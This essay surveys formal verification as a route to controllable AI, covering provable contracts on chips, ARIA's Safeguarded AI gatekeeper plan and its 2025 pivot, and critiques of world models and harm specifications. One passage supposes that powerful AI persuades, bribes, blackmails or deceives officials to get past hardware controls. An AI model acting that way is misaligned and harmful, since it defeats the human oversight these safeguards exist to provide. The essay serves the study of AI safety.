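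The model can also be wrong in ways that its stated uncertainty does not cover. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the policy satisfies the specification in the model, the policy will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. The true probability may be higher, because an error in the model does not necessarily cause harm.

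A robot that makes one decision a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To guarantee a 99% chance of a year without an error, ε, the chance of an error at each step, must be no more than about one in 52 million. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, showing this from experience alone would take about 157 million steps without an error, or 300 years for one robot. A thousand robots could collect the data in under four months, but only if their working conditions matched those of the first robot.

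Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and, if any appear, switching to a trustworthy backup controller. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, then verifying it again. A guarantee for one day needs a much less accurate model than a guarantee for one year. However, renewing a 99% daily guarantee for a year without improving the model would leave a guarantee of only 2.6% for the whole year.

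### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made an earlier and more sweeping proposal. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof of safety, and computer chips would run only code that came with such a proof. This extends Necula's proof-carrying code from packet filters to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

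Secure hardware would also control physical devices by checking formal conditions before a drone takes off or a laboratory machine makes DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro call these conditions provable contracts. Other contracts would set the rules for changing these contracts, for example by requiring a vote. A terrorist group using AI to make and release a virus would then have to get past separate checks on the design software, the computer chips, the DNA machine and the drones.

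Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that it is controversial to expect powerful AI systems to run as conventional code instead of neural networks. They argue that a network's advantage is in learning, so once it has learned a task, a verified program could replace it without losing performance. The evidence is still small in scale. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same idea, cites a verified addition program like the one MIPS extracted and calls it a toy example.

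Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

Failing to prove a property from a set of axioms does not show that the real system lacks it, because the axioms may allow situations that do not exist in reality. For example, if the axioms describe a building's lock but not its door, they are consistent with a door made of paper. It is then impossible to prove that the door will keep a burglar out, even though the real door may be steel. The missing proof is still useful because it reveals a gap in the description.

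### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

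In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million budgeted for that part to its open-source tools for modeling and proof.

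ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress disproved this. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run equally dangerous models without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

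ARIA is now providing £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the call for proposals also offered £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack the systems. Such attacks are a good test because they can expose threats that the specifications left out.

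The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. For example, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing applications with industrial partners. University of Oxford (2025) describes another early project, on formal guarantees for AI that analyzes business processes. ARIA has not reported a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee it originally wanted to demonstrate.

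### Modeling bodies and societies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with programming and software faults making up about 20% of the risk. Eliminating those faults would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

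Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Some of the proposals avoid this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If such a machine only has to reject sequences on a list, the proof is about strings of letters and doesn't require simulating a body. But a new pathogen would not be on the list. They also propose an AI that could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

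Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one working plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

Proponents also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a better argument, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library responds that the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather see that effort go directly into identifying threats. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates and objects mainly to calling the results guarantees.

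### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for specifying harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have led to 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the default and the scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it would be a challenge, "to put it mildly", to apply the formula in a complex world model.

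Engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even if they cannot specify it for every part. For example, nobody has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, but a rule that a car must not hit anyone is fairly easy to state. Some of the difficulty then moves to the world model, which has to describe how often the camera misses people and in what conditions.

Harm to others is hard to specify even when only software is involved. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that its messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need an accurate model of every database it might contact.

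Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications differ. AI has become much better at this since 2024, but the errors in reference specifications described earlier show that people and AI systems still miss problems in short programming tasks. An AI can also point out that the choice of default matters, but that doesn't entitle it to make the choice. Ammann therefore includes research on how affected people can deliberate about acceptable risks.

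### The machine behind the proof

Even if a proof about a machine is correct, a buyer may not know whether it describes the machine they bought. Dickson points out that the buyer would have to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden circuits, and that someone using a chatbot online cannot inspect the hardware at all. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let parties who distrust each other cooperate, as verification did under nuclear treaties. But nuclear inspectors visit the sites, and Dickson argues that proofs about physical systems would also need intensive, continuous inspection.

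Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their secret keys when sensors detect tampering. They admit that attackers could trigger the erasure to disable a system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. According to Ammann, showing an outsider that a proof applies to a particular system is still an open problem.

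People are another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AI to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, which is one reason they want hardware to enforce the rules. But hardware that requires three officials' signatures would still accept them if an AI had deceived all three.

### Competing with unrestricted systems

A safe system does little good if people choose a more capable one without its restrictions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* expresses doubt that explicitly written software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, so each new system would take less effort to check. Even then, a verified system might be less capable than an unrestricted one.

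Tegmark and Omohundro would make the restrictions compulsory, with a global standard for powerful chips. This would remove the competitive problem if every important manufacturer complied. ARIA's reasons for changing course suggest such agreement is not close.

Some people in online AI safety discussions make a more basic objection, that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. One system they discuss, HOUDINI, joins small trained networks into readable programs. A user can see how the networks fit together, but each network is still opaque.

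The best counterexamples come from narrower tasks. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems. One of these systems was a helicopter with people on board. The components were conventional software, so this is evidence that verified software can protect the systems around an AI. It doesn't contradict the forum argument, which is about general-purpose AI.

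AI has greatly extended this narrower approach. Dickson predicted that AI would not greatly help formal methods counter serious AI threats until superintelligence, if ever. That already looks too pessimistic for cyberattacks, since AI systems now write verified software that would once have taken experts years. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modeling the physical world, and better theorem provers do not resolve them.

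### Audit trails instead of complete proofs

Auditors need much less than a guarantee about the whole world. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, check whether a company has risk-management procedures but not whether its AI makes correct decisions. It calls for systems that support verification of rules, traceability of decisions and correction of mistakes. A system needs only one of these to qualify for the survey, so it can qualify with a readable record of its decisions and no proof.

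Suppose an insurer's AI rejects a claim because a network read the treatment date on the form as May 3 and a rule rejects claims for treatment before the policy began on June 1. The log contains the date, the rule and the result, so an auditor can rerun the rule and check the date against the form, where it may be July 3. If the rule is wrong, the insurer can change it without retraining the network.

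This requires no world model and no general definition of harm. But Guo and colleagues go too far when they say such a log turns a black box into a "glass box", because the log does not show why the network misread the date. The log also helps only if someone compares it with the original documents.

A survey found 150 eligible papers among 191, after removing duplicates. Papers had to propose or evaluate a neurosymbolic design for at least one of the three purposes, so the count reflects interest in the idea and does not show that auditors catch more errors with such systems.

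Traceability is most useful when people can reverse a decision. For example, an insurer can pay a wrongly rejected claim a month late. But if a laboratory machine makes a dangerous virus and someone releases it, a log can help investigators find the cause but cannot undo the release.
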